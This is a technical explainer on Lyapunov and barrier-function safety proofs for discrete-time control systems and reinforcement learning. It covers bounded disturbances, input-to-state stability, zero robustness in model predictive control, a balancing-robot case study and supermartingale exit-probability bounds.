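# Lyapunov-function safety guarantees for discrete-time control and reinforcement learning with bounded rewards

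## What does a Lyapunov function prove about a system that moves in steps?

A Lyapunov function assigns a non-negative number to every state of a system, and each time the system moves, this number falls or rises by no more than a known amount. If the number cannot rise past some level, a system that starts below that level stays below it. Control engineers use this fact to prove that a robot arm or an aircraft will stay within its limits, without simulating every path it might take. Aleksandr Lyapunov devised the method for differential equations, in which time is continuous. Digital controllers read their sensors and send commands at intervals. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, also usually treats time as a sequence of steps. Lyapunov's argument still works for systems that move in steps, and it is shorter, but one shortcut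 from continuous time no longer works.

### States, policies and costs

The state x describes the system now. For a heated room, x could be the difference in degrees between the temperature and its target. Once a minute, a controller reads x and sets the heating according to a policy, the rule that picks an action from the state. The room and policy together form the closed-loop system x+ = f(x), where x+ is the next state. If the policy halves the difference every minute, then x+ = 0.5x, and a room 4 degrees too warm is 2 degrees too warm a minute later. A disturbance w is an influence that the policy does not choose, such as an open window. The next state is then x+ = f(x, w), and a worst-case proof has to hold for every w that could occur.

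*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) describes the goal of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the largest discounted sum of rewards, where each step earns a reward. Control engineers more often minimize a sum of costs, as Perkins and Barto (2002) do in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. A cost k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value function J(x) is the sum of all discounted costs from a starting state x. In the room, with a cost of |x| per minute and γ = 0.9, starting at 4 degrees gives J(4) = 4 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 + … ≈ 7.3.

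A reward is bounded if its size never exceeds a fixed limit, however far the state is from its target. Suppose the reward is −1 for every minute the room spends more than 2 degrees off target and 0 otherwise. This reward is bounded, and it is the same for a room 30 degrees off as for a room 3 degrees off.

Value functions and Lyapunov functions both assign a number to each state, and the literature often writes V for either. The table of notation in Kushwaha and Biron's review lists both meanings for V. The value function J follows from whatever cost and policy are chosen, while a Lyapunov function V has to satisfy an inequality. In the room example with cost |x|, J is also a Lyapunov function because it halves every minute. Nothing so far guarantees that J will be one for other costs or systems.

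### Why the state cannot leave a sublevel set

In a closed-loop system with its target state at 0, f(0) = 0. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines a Lyapunov function for such a system as a continuous function V with V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state, and V(f(x)) ≤ V(x). Perkins and Barto compare V to energy, such as the kinetic energy a rolling ball loses to friction until it stops. V need not be a physical quantity, though. For the heated room, V(x) = |x| works.

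For a linear system x+ = Ax, where the matrix A shrinks every state to 0 in the long run, we can construct a Lyapunov function by choosing a cost xᵀQx that is positive everywhere except at 0 and adding it up, undiscounted, over the whole future. The sum is finite and has the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P solves AᵀPA − P = −Q. V falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. For example, x+ = 0.5x with cost x² gives V(x) = (4/3)x², which drops to (1/3)x² one step later. Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that no general procedure finds a Lyapunov function for an arbitrary nonlinear system.

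For any level b, the states with V(x) ≤ b form a sublevel set. A set is forward invariant if the system, once inside, never leaves. The central result is that a sublevel set is forward invariant if no step from a state in the set increases V.

Suppose V(f(x)) ≤ V(x) for every x in the sublevel set where V(x) ≤ b, and the system starts at some x₀ in that set. Then V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) ≤ b, so x₁ is in the set too. The same argument applies to x₁, then to x₂, and so on, so the system never leaves the set.

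The Lyapunov condition only has to be checked for one step from each state, whereas a direct proof of safety would have to follow every possible trajectory forever. To guarantee safety, the sublevel set must also lie inside the set of safe states, as *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains.

The proof uses neither the continuity of V nor the target state, so it shows only that the state stays in the sublevel set, which can include points far from the target. Let V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴), which is 0 at 0 and positive elsewhere, and let the system be x+ = 1/x, with 0 staying at 0. Since V(1/x) = V(x) for every nonzero x, V never rises. But a state that starts at 0.01 moves to 100 in one step. It is still in its sublevel set, which consists of the interval from −0.01 to 0.01 and all points at least 100 away from 0.

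Bof and colleagues exclude such cases from their global theorem by requiring V to grow without limit as the state moves away, which makes every sublevel set bounded. A different remedy suits a V checked only in a limited region, as is usual when V is a neural network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, work inside a box, a fixed range for each coordinate of the state. At every state in the box where V is below a level b, they require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction and the next state to stay in the box. Without the second requirement, the state could leave the box and land where V is low but has not been checked.

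### Staying in a set, staying near a target, converging to it

When people say that a Lyapunov function "proves stability", they may mean any of several properties. Safety means that the state stays in a set that contains no failures. A target state is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that the system stays within ε of the target whenever it starts within δ of it. Asymptotic stability also requires the system to converge to the target from all starting states close enough to it. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the system converges to the target.

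None of the simpler properties implies the others. The system x+ = x, which never moves, is stable at 0, but no trajectory that starts elsewhere converges to 0. The system with x+ = 10x when |x| < 1 and x+ = 0 otherwise converges to 0 but is not stable there. Every start reaches 0 within finitely many steps, but 0.05 first goes to 0.5 and then to 5, and a start a million times closer to 0 makes an equally large excursion. If 5 is a failure state, a proof of convergence does not rule out reaching it.

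A system can also be safe without having a target. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use the running example of a vehicle on a race track, whose safety limits include a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second. Because the vehicle is not allowed to stop, the permitted set contains no rest state for it to be stable around, but we can still ask whether it stays on the track.

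Perkins and colleagues designed several controllers for swinging up a pendulum in which a weighted coin toss at each time step decides whether a learner or a fixed controller acts. The fixed controller always lowers the Lyapunov function by at least some minimum amount. If the learner may take any action, the pendulum still reaches the target region with probability one, because the fixed controller eventually gets enough turns in a row, but the state isn't confined to any particular region in the meantime. If the learner may choose only actions that do not raise the function, the state never leaves a sublevel set after entering it.

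Which conclusion one may draw depends on the inequality and on what else is true of V and f:

| What holds | What follows |
|---|---|
| V(x+) ≤ V(x) on a sublevel set | The state stays in that set |
| The same near the target, with V and f continuous, V(0) = 0 and V > 0 elsewhere | The target is stable |
| As above, with V(x+) < V(x) at every state except the target | The target is asymptotically stable |
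| V is positive outside a set T, and each step from outside T either enters T or lowers V by at least a fixed Δ | The state enters T within V(x₀)/Δ steps, rounded up |

The last row is a theorem of Perkins and Barto, and it is the only one that limits how many steps the system can take to reach its target. Requiring only that V decrease doesn't give such a limit, because the decreases can get smaller and smaller.

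### What a step can jump over

In continuous time, checking a set's boundary is enough to tell whether the state can be kept inside, because the state moves along an unbroken path and cannot leave without crossing the boundary. In the form of Nagumo's theorem that Wang and colleagues give, some policy can hold the state in a closed set if and only if, at every boundary point, some action directs the velocity into the set or along its boundary.

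A step can pass over the boundary without ever touching it. Consider this system:

- x+ = 0.5x if |x| > 0.2
- x+ = 10x if |x| ≤ 0.2

Suppose V(x) = |x| and the set is |x| ≤ 1. Each step halves V when |x| is between 0.2 and 1, but the state 0.15 jumps to 1.5, which is outside the set. An engineer who tested only states with |x| ≥ 0.2 would miss this failure.

Every start except 0, not just 0.15, leaves the set, returns one step later and leaves again, forever. Halving eventually brings every state above 0.2 into the band between 0.1 and 0.2, and the next step multiplies it by ten, which puts it outside the set. Smaller states grow tenfold and eventually reach the same band. The same thing can happen when f is continuous. Joining the two pieces of the map with a steep line between 0.2 and 0.21 would remove the jump at 0.2, and 0.15 would still go to 1.5.

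Specialists know that the edge test fails for discrete systems. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, avoid Nagumo's theorem in their proofs for this reason, and *Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) states that the theorem does not extend to discrete systems. *Finite Alphabet Control of Logistic Networks with Discrete Uncertainty* (2011) notes an exception for linear systems whose inputs can take any value. Linearity helps when the set is convex and bounded and the policy is already fixed, because every interior point lies on a line between two edge points, and a linear map sends it to a point on the line between their images. If both images are in the set, so is everything between them.

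For nonlinear systems, the condition has to hold on the whole set, or at least at every state from which a single step could leave it. If no step moves the state by more than some distance d, the condition only needs to hold in a band of width d along the inside of the edge. In the example, one step can move the state by 1.8 and no point of the set is more than 1 from the edge, so the band covers the whole set.

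Some textbook arguments also treat the system as if it moved continuously. To prove stability, Bof and colleagues take the lowest value of V on a sphere around the target and argue that a state inside the sphere with a lower V can never leave. A continuous path would have to cross the sphere to leave, but a discrete step can jump over it and land at a distant state where V is low again, as with x+ = 1/x. The theorem is still correct because it assumes that f is continuous, and a continuous f sends states near the target only to other states near the target. To fix the proof, one can take the lowest value of V over a shell thick enough that no step from the region it encloses can jump over it.

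A set can be forward invariant even if V sometimes rises inside it. In the example, the larger set |x| ≤ 2 is forward invariant because states with |x| up to 0.2 move to states with |x| ≤ 2, and all the others halve. V rises at many states in that set but never above 2. The system is therefore safe with respect to |x| ≤ 2, even though the target is not stable.

In discrete time, the proof also covers only the moments when the controller takes a reading, and no condition on V can extend it to the time between readings. A vehicle that is on the track at two consecutive readings may have cut a corner in between. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who controls a physical system through sampled readings has to deal with those intervals separately.

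### Barrier functions: certifying a set without a target

If safety is the only concern, a target state is unnecessary baggage. A discrete-time barrier function h drops it. It is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside, and at every state of the safe set it satisfies

h(x+) ≥ (1 − α) h(x), with 0 < α ≤ 1.

In each step, h may lose at most a fraction α of its value. After k steps, h is at least (1 − α)ᵏ times its starting value, which is not negative, so the state is still in the set. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this condition but writes γ for α, and γ is not a discount factor there. With a small α, the system can approach the edge only slowly. With α = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe.

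The barrier condition sets a lower bound on h, while the Lyapunov condition sets an upper bound on V. *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) compares the two bounds, one decaying from below and the other from above. The more important difference is how much movement each condition allows. Suppose the room must stay within 2 degrees of its target, and let h(x) = 2 − |x| with α = 0.5. A drift from 0 to 1 degree halves h from 2 to 1, which the barrier condition permits. The Lyapunov condition with V = |x| forbids this drift because V rises. Every Lyapunov function yields a barrier function, since h = b − V is non-negative exactly on the sublevel set and does not fall when V does not rise. But not every barrier function yields a Lyapunov function, as the example of the vehicle that may never stop shows.

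The barrier test correctly rejects the jump example. With h(x) = 1 − |x|, h is 0.85 at the state 0.15 and −0.5 at its successor. We find this failure only by testing 0.15, so we still have to check the whole set.

Ahmadi and colleagues go further and state that a set is forward invariant if and only if it has a discrete-time barrier function. Safety guarantees rely on the "if" direction, which is correct. The "only if" direction fails under their definition, which does not let the barrier function h drop from a positive value to 0 in one step. For example, a system that sends every state between −1 and 1 to 1 never leaves that interval, but h must be positive inside the interval and 0 at its ends, so it drops to 0 in one step. Allowing α = 1 permits this drop and makes the statement true.

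When the policy has not been chosen, at least one action at each safe state must satisfy the condition. A function h with this property is a control barrier function. A controller can then replace the action a task calls for with the nearest one that satisfies the condition. For many continuous-time systems, the constraint is linear in the action, so a computer can find that nearest action quickly. In discrete time, as Wang and colleagues note, the problem is generally nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck on a suboptimal answer. They also point out that different barrier functions for the same system certify different safe sets, often smaller than necessary. The largest possible safe set is the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. On the race track, it shrinks away from the walls as speed increases, because a faster vehicle needs more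 room to turn or brake.

A barrier function can also guarantee recovery after a system leaves the safe set. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) reverse the sign, so that h ≤ 0 marks the safe set, and add the condition that some action must lower h from every unsafe state in a larger region around that set. If the actions that meet these conditions also keep the state in the larger region, the safe set is asymptotically stable. If an unexpected disturbance then pushes the system out of the safe set but not out of the larger region, the system will converge back to the set, though not necessarily to a particular state in it.

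### From Lyapunov's thesis to reinforcement learning

Lyapunov defended his thesis, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*, in Kharkiv in 1892, but few people took notice for decades. Nikolai Chetaev revived the theory in Kazan in the 1930s, and interest surged during the Cold War, when engineers found that it could handle the strong nonlinearities of aerospace guidance. In 1960 Kalman and Bertram published a two-part survey whose second part treated discrete time. They observed that a system can descend on the same Lyapunov function in more than one way, which leaves room to optimise something else. Perkins and Barto trace their work to that remark and credit Singh and colleagues with a close precursor from 1994, a robot that learned to blend two Lyapunov functions and avoided collisions whatever blend it chose. Perkins and Barto's method gives the learner only actions that lower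 a known Lyapunov function, so the guarantee holds even while the learner is still making mistakes. On a simulated robot arm without noise, the highest cost in any test trial was 2,412 with this restriction and 244,510 without it, although the unrestricted learner had a lower average cost by the end of training, 284 against 320. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) brought Lyapunov functions to constrained Markov decision processes, in which a learner maximises its reward while keeping other running totals under set limits. Kushwaha and Biron report that the field has shifted decisively since 2017 towards methods that learn without a model of f.

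## How far can the function rise in one step, and what bounded set remains?

Suppose the heated room is exactly on target when a draught from an open window cools it by 1 degree. V(x) = |x| rises from 0 to 1, which violates the condition V(x+) ≤ V(x). No policy could have prevented this, because the controller reacts only at its next reading. A safety proof for a disturbed system therefore has to let V rise sometimes. What we can still prove depends on how far V rises in one step and on whether the policy brings it back down afterwards.

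### Decay plus a bounded rise

The standard assumption is that, for every state and every disturbance that could occur,

V(x+) ≤ ρV(x) + c.

The policy shrinks V by the decay factor ρ, which is less than 1, and the disturbance adds at most the one-step rise bound c. After two steps, V is at most ρ²V(x₀) + ρc + c. Each further step multiplies the total by ρ and adds another c, so after t steps

V(x_t) ≤ ρᵗV(x₀) + c(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ).

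The effect of the starting value shrinks toward zero. The effects of the disturbances add up, but each one also shrinks over time, so their sum never exceeds c/(1 − ρ), the ultimate bound. If the policy halves the room's error every minute (ρ = 0.5) and draughts or sunshine shift the temperature by up to 1 degree a minute (c = 1), the ultimate bound is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 degrees. A room that starts 4 degrees too warm is at most 3 degrees off after one minute, 2.5 after two and 2.25 after three.

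The same inequality gives forward-invariant sets. If b is at least c/(1 − ρ) and V(x) ≤ b, then V(x+) ≤ ρb + c, which is at most b because c ≤ (1 − ρ)b. The state therefore stays in the sublevel set under every admissible disturbance. Control engineers call such a set robustly positively invariant. Lower levels have no such guarantee. For example, a room 1 degree off target can be 1.5 degrees off a minute later.

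For nonlinear systems, the inequality often holds only in a region around the target, so the sublevel set has to fit inside that region. If b is the highest level whose sublevel set fits, the proof can cover only disturbances for which c is at most (1 − ρ)b.

We can also prove safety with a function that never rises. Let W(x) be the larger of V(x) and the ultimate bound c/(1 − ρ). V falls when it is above this bound and cannot rise past it from below, so no disturbance can raise W. *Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses the term "robust barrier certificate" for a function that is at most 0 at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never higher after a step. W minus a constant is such a function if the set where W is at most that constant contains every starting state and no unsafe ones.

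To find c, one usually starts from a proof without disturbances. Suppose V(f(x, 0)) ≤ ρV(x) and the disturbance moves the next state by at most a distance d. If V has a Lipschitz constant L, its values at two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. The disturbance then adds at most Ld to V, so c = Ld works. In the room, L = 1 and d = 1. If w is unbounded, as with Gaussian noise, this calculation gives no finite c, and one has to ask how likely the system is to stay in the set.

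A Lipschitz constant for the system gives a similar bound without V. In the systems that Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues study, changing x changes the next state by at most L_x times as much, and changing w changes it by at most L_w times as much. If L_x < 1, two runs that start together but meet different disturbances stay within L_w D_w/(1 − L_x) of each other, where D_w is the largest difference between two admissible disturbances. For the room, this bound is 4 degrees, with one run 2 degrees too warm and the other 2 degrees too cold. Many stable systems do not satisfy L_x < 1 because they enlarge some differences before shrinking them, but a well-chosen V can account for this.

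### One system, several bounds

The ultimate bound depends on the analysis as well as on the system. Consider x+ = 0.8x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1. With V(x) = |x|, the inequality holds for ρ = 0.8 and c = 0.1, so the ultimate bound is |x| ≤ 0.5. No analysis could give a smaller bound, because if w is 0.1 at every step, a system that starts at 0 goes to 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on, and approaches 0.5.

Now take V(x) = x², the one-dimensional case of the quadratic functions that engineers use most. The next value is

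(0.8x + w)² = 0.64x² + 1.6xw + w².

The cross term 1.6xw mixes state and disturbance, and we have to split it between ρ and c. For any weight ε > 0, it is at most ε(0.8x)² + w²/ε, because the square of √ε·0.8x − w/√ε cannot be negative. This gives

V(x+) ≤ 0.64(1 + ε)V(x) + 0.01(1 + 1/ε).

A weight of 0.25 gives ρ = 0.8 and c = 0.05, so x² is ultimately at most 0.25 and |x| at most 0.5, which is the exact answer. Other weights do worse:

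| Analysis | ρ | c | Ultimate bound, as a distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = x², ε = 0.1 | 0.704 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| V = x², ε = 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| V = x², ε = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| V = x², ε = 0.6 | 1.024 | 0.027 | none |
| V = x², c from a Lipschitz constant | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

With ε = 0.6, the factor exceeds 1, so the inequality gives no bound, although the system is as stable as before. Faster decay also does not necessarily mean a smaller set. The weight 0.1 has a lower ρ than the weight 0.25, but its c is more than twice as large.

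The last row uses the Lipschitz recipe. Since x² gets steeper without limit, no single Lipschitz constant holds everywhere, so we have to choose a region. If |x| ≤ 1, the next state lies within 0.9 of 0, where the slope of x² is at most 1.8, so c = 1.8 × 0.1. This bound is loose because the recipe uses the steepest slope in the region for every state.

The split is exact when w = ε(0.8x). In the worst case, x = 0.5 and w = 0.1, so the weight ε that makes it exact is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. We can work this out by hand in one dimension. For a robot with a dozen coordinates, the exact set is usually unknown, so we can't easily tell how much of a bound's size is due to the robot's dynamics and how much to looseness introduced by the algebra.

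The excess in the bound makes planning more restrictive than necessary. One common method plans a path as if there were no disturbances and uses a simple policy to correct deviations from it. For a linear system, the deviation obeys an equation like the one above, so if it starts at 0 it never exceeds 0.5. To keep the real state within 2 of the target, the planner then has to keep the planned path within 1.5. If an engineer could prove only a bound of 0.71, the planned path would have to stay within 1.29.

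### When V can jump from low levels

Suppose we know only that V never rises from a state where it exceeds some level a, and rises by at most c from all other states. Then the sublevel set V ≤ a + c is forward invariant, because a step from a state with V ≤ a brings V to at most a + c, and a step from a state with a < V ≤ a + c does not raise V.

The earlier system multiplied small states by ten and halved the rest. With V(x) = |x|, a is 0.2 and c is 1.8, because V can rise from 0.2 to 2 in one step. The invariant set is therefore |x| ≤ 2.

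Adding the largest one-step rise to the level a can give a larger set than necessary. In the system x+ = 0.8x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and V = |x|, V can rise only from below a = 0.5 and by at most 0.1, which gives the set |x| ≤ 0.6. But V can rise by the full 0.1 only from x = 0, and it can barely rise from just below 0.5. The highest value V can reach in one step from level a or below is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, which gives the smaller set |x| ≤ 0.5.

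If nothing limits how far the function can rise in one step, a decrease at high levels does not prove that the state stays bounded. *ISS-Lyapunov Functions for Discontinuous Discrete-Time Systems* (Grüne and Kellett, 2014) gives a system with disturbance w in which |x| at least halves at every step from a state with |x| ≥ |w|. When w stays at 1, the next state is 1/|x| if |x| is between 0 and 1, and 1/(2|x|) if |x| is 1 or more. Starting from 0.5, the state goes to 2, 0.25, 4, 0.125, 8 and so on, with each peak twice the previous one. Each fall takes the state closer to 0 than the last, so the next jump is larger. Any constant nonzero w, however small, also produces unbounded growth from states that start close enough to 0.

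Grüne and Kellett repair the condition by adding a limit on the value V can reach in one step from states where V is low. This limit depends only on the size of the disturbance. It holds automatically for continuous systems with a continuous V, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a largest value. Policies that switch between actions make the closed loop discontinuous, so one must check that the limit holds.

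A still weaker assumption is that V rises by at most c per step, with no knowledge of when it falls. After t steps V is at most V(x₀) + ct, so a system that must stay at or below level b is safe for (b − V(x₀))/c steps, rounded down. If the heating fails and the room drifts by at most 0.1 degrees a minute, a room on target stays within 2 degrees for 20 minutes. That may be long enough to repair the heating or switch to a backup controller. Proving safety for longer requires knowing that V falls at some point, though not necessarily at every step.

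### Input-to-state stability

A fixed c has to cover the worst disturbance, so the ultimate bound stays the same on a calm day. We get more if the allowance depends on the disturbance that actually occurs:

V(f(x, w)) ≤ ρV(x) + σ(|w|),

where σ is 0 when there is no disturbance and grows with its size. Eduardo Sontag had introduced the corresponding stability property, input-to-state stability, for continuous time, and Jiang and Wang (2001), in *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, developed the theory for systems that move in steps. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, defines it by the inequality

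|x_t| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + g(largest |w| so far).

The term β depends on the starting distance and decays to 0 over time, while g depends only on the disturbances and is 0 if there are none. For x+ = 0.8x + w, the inequality becomes |x_t| ≤ 0.8ᵗ|x₀| + 5 × (largest |w| so far). The factor 5 is 1/(1 − 0.8), and if |w| ≤ 0.1, the disturbance term is at most 0.5.

If the disturbances die out, the state converges to the target. Eventually all remaining disturbances are tiny, and the state at that moment can be treated as a new starting point. The influence of that starting point fades, leaving only the effect of the tiny disturbances.

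If disturbances persist, convergence to the target is generally impossible. When some admissible w can move the state off the target, V rises from 0 to a positive number in that step, and this can happen again every time the state returns. No choice of V or policy prevents this. Convergence is still possible if the disturbance has no effect at the target. In x+ = (0.8 + w)x, again with |w| ≤ 0.1, the disturbance changes how strongly the system contracts but has no effect at 0. Each step shrinks |x| by at least 10%, so the state converges.

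Grüne and Kellett prove that a system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a V satisfying the inequality above, for any chosen ρ between 0 and 1, even if the system is discontinuous. ρ can be chosen freely because V can be rescaled, and as they point out, exponential decay of V therefore doesn't show how fast the state itself converges. For example, the undisturbed system x+ = x/(1 + |x|) goes from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and takes 99 steps to reach 0.01. Yet V(x) = exp(−1/|x|), with V(0) = 0, falls by 63% at every step. This V can also be small when the state is still far from the target, since V = 0.01 at |x| ≈ 0.22. An ultimate bound on V therefore has to be converted into a distance before it is compared with a safety limit.

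A system that converges without disturbances may not be input-to-state stable. For example, suppose a heating and cooling unit can correct a room's temperature by at most 1 degree a minute. Without disturbances, the room reaches its target from any starting temperature. If the sun adds 1.1 degrees a minute, the error goes from 0 to 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and keeps growing. Here V(x) = |x| falls by at most 1 per step however large it is, so no ρ below 1 works for all states. Grüne and Kellett show that the system would still be input-to-state stable if the largest possible fall in V exceeded the largest amount any disturbance could add.

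All real actuators have limits of this kind. Rawlings remarks that every control system fails under large enough disturbances, and gives the Fukushima reactor and the tsunami as his example. He therefore asks only that disturbances below some positive bound cannot push the state out of a given set, and that the system is input-to-state stable within that set.

### Zero robustness

A stable system might not tolerate even a very small disturbance if V has a sudden jump. The bound c = Ld shrinks with d, but it requires V to have a Lipschitz constant, and a function with a jump has none. A tiny error in the next state can then double the value of V.

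Such jumps occur in model predictive control, a method common in the chemical industry. At every step, the controller computes the plan that minimizes a cost function over the next N steps, carries out only the first action, and plans again from the new state. This minimum cost serves as V. V can jump between neighbouring states when a constraint makes the best plan from one impossible from the other.

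Teel warned in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that some of these controllers have no robustness. In his example, the state has two coordinates, the action u lies between −1 and 1, and the next state is (x₁(1 − u), |x|u), where |x| is the distance from the origin. The controller plans two steps ahead, and every plan must end at the origin. If x₁ is not 0, the only such plan is u = 1 followed by u = 0, so the system moves to (0, |x|). If x₁ is 0, the controller chooses u = 0 and the system moves to the origin. From (1, 1) it goes to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0), and no starting state needs more than two steps.

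If a small number δ > 0 is added to both coordinates after every step, the first coordinate is never exactly 0, so the controller always chooses u = 1 and the second coordinate grows by at least δ each time. With δ = 0.001, the state is more than 1 away from the origin after 1,000 steps and keeps moving outwards.

The proof can fail when the Lyapunov function is discontinuous. Let V(x) = |x| where x₁ = 0 and 2|x| everywhere else. Without disturbances, V at least halves in every step. But a disturbance of size δ, however small, can push the state off the line x₁ = 0 and add about |x| to V, so no constant c bounds the increase for all states.

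In *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) collected further cases, beyond Teel's example, in which arbitrarily small disturbances destabilise a controller that is stable without them. In a conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), the same group identified two sources of the failure, which are limits on the state and, as in Teel's example, a required end point combined with a short planning horizon. They also noted that the failure can occur only if both V and the policy are discontinuous. In *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) report that linear systems with quadratic costs and flat-sided constraint sets are not subject to this failure.

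This problem cannot occur when V is continuous. Kellett and Teel (2006), in *On the Robustness of KL-stability for Difference Inclusions*, prove that a continuous Lyapunov function implies robust stability, and that every robustly stable system has a smooth one. The theorem guarantees that some disturbance size is harmless but doesn't give that size. Calculating it still requires finding ρ and c.

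The converse does not hold for a particular V, which may be discontinuous even in a robust system. *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) gives an example in which an action u moves the first coordinate by u and the second by u³. The controller has three steps to reach the origin, and V is the cost of its best plan. V jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, which runs up to the origin. After one action, the state must be one from which two more actions can reach the origin. All such states lie away from the curve, and their distance from it grows with their distance from the origin. A small disturbance can therefore push the state across the curve only close to the origin, where the jump in V is tiny.

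Rawlings gives a more general reason why many of these controllers are robust. Most designs require the plan to end in a small region around the target instead of exactly on it. After a small disturbance, the rest of the old plan still ends in that region, and the cost of a fixed plan changes continuously with the state even where the cost of the best plan does not. The new best plan costs no more than the old one, so V rises by at most a small amount beyond its normal fall. This argument fails in Teel's example because the plan has to end at a single point, and the slightest disturbance makes the old plan miss it.

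### A balancing robot

For a real machine, a proof may cover only extremely small disturbances. Fici and Ducard (2026), in *Implicit Predecessor-Based Region of Attraction Estimation and Robust Invariance Analysis*, study a small robot that balances on two wheels. Its state is its position, speed, tilt and tilt rate. A controller sets the motor voltage every hundredth of a second as a fixed linear function of these four numbers, within limits of ±2.2 volts. Their Lyapunov function, V(x) = xᵀPx, is computed from a linear approximation of the closed loop.

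Without disturbances, they prove that V falls at every state within a distance of 0.0272 from upright, or about 1.6 degrees if only the tilt is off. When they add a disturbance of up to 0.75 microvolts to the motor voltage, the proof covers only distances between 0.00203 and 0.0262. The disturbance may outweigh the decay closer in, and the nonlinear terms may outweigh it further out.

Fici and Ducard conclude that the robot cannot leave its certified set under such disturbances. Their proof shows that V falls within a ring, but V could still rise from inside the ring's inner radius, and they give no limit on that rise. This omission matters because, with the matrices in the paper, the sublevel sets are ellipsoids more than 20 times as long as they are wide, while the ring's outer radius is only 13 times its inner radius. Any sublevel set that fits within the outer radius therefore has boundary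 points inside the inner radius, where the proof does not show that V falls. The conclusion is probably still correct, because a disturbance this small shifts the state by only about 0.0000005 per step, but the proof needs that extra calculation.

The physical robot tolerated far larger disturbances. While it drove at 0.5 metres per second, the researchers added voltage pulses of up to 1.4 volts, nearly two million times the certified disturbance, and it recovered from a tilt error of about 12 degrees. At 1 metre per second, the tilt error reached about 29 degrees and the robot fell. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since each pulse lasted 0.02 seconds and the certificate covers disturbances that never stop. Even so, Fici and Ducard call their certificate conservative. Much of the slack comes from the kind of algebra that turned 0.5 into 0.87 above. Motor voltage acts mostly on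 the tilt rate, and V is comparatively flat in that direction, but inequalities between norms treat every disturbance as if it acted in the direction where V is steepest.

A different method gives a much larger region, containing every state from which the model enters the certified set within 1,500 steps, or 15 seconds. This test correctly predicted both the recovery and the fall, and the region's boundary closely matched the results of 5,000 simulated starts. But the test does not account for disturbances during those steps, so the guarantee against disturbances still covers only the small set around the upright position.

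## How likely is the system to stay in the set when disturbances are random?

The ultimate bound holds even for the worst possible sequence of disturbances, which rarely occurs. For x+ = 0.8x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, that bound was 0.5. If w is drawn independently and uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step, the standard deviation of the state settles at about 0.096, so the bound is more than five standard deviations from zero.

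If we know something about how likely each disturbance is, we can instead use the exit probability, which is the chance that the state is outside the safe set at one or more of the next K steps. The designer can match K to the length of a task and decide what risk is acceptable. However, the guarantee permits some failures and depends on the designer's assumptions about the distribution of the disturbance w.

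### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

Computing an exit probability exactly usually requires tracking the whole distribution of the state through all K steps. As with Lyapunov functions, a one-step condition can replace this calculation, but the condition now applies to an average.

A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is no higher than its current value. A gambler's money is an example if no bet in the casino favours the gambler. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that, under mild conditions, no rule for choosing when to stop can raise the expected value of a supermartingale, a key result called the optional stopping theorem. The gambler therefore can't expect to make a profit by choosing when to leave.

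A barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the safe set. Suppose h never exceeds some cap B and does not fall on average, so E[h(x+)] ≥ h(x), where E is the expected value over the disturbances. Then W = B − h is a non-negative supermartingale, and it exceeds B exactly when the system is outside the safe set.

Stop the system at its first exit, or at step K if it has not left by then. The expected value of W at that moment is at most its starting value, B − h(x₀). It is also at least B times the exit probability, because W is above B after an exit and at least 0 otherwise. Dividing by B gives

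exit probability ≤ 1 − h(x₀)/B.

This bound applies an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. It does not depend on K, so it holds for any number of steps. According to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), researchers first combined Ville's inequality with barrier functions to bound risk over an infinite horizon. Later work on finite horizons let the function drift in the unsafe direction by a limited amount per step. If h may fall by up to c per step on average, the bound becomes 1 − (h(x₀) − cK)/B. If h may lose up to a fraction α per step on average, the bound becomes 1 − (1 − α)ᴷh(x₀)/B. Even a small α can raise the bound substantially over a long horizon. With h(x₀) = 5, B = 10 and K = 100, an α of 0.01 raises it from 0.5 to 0.82.

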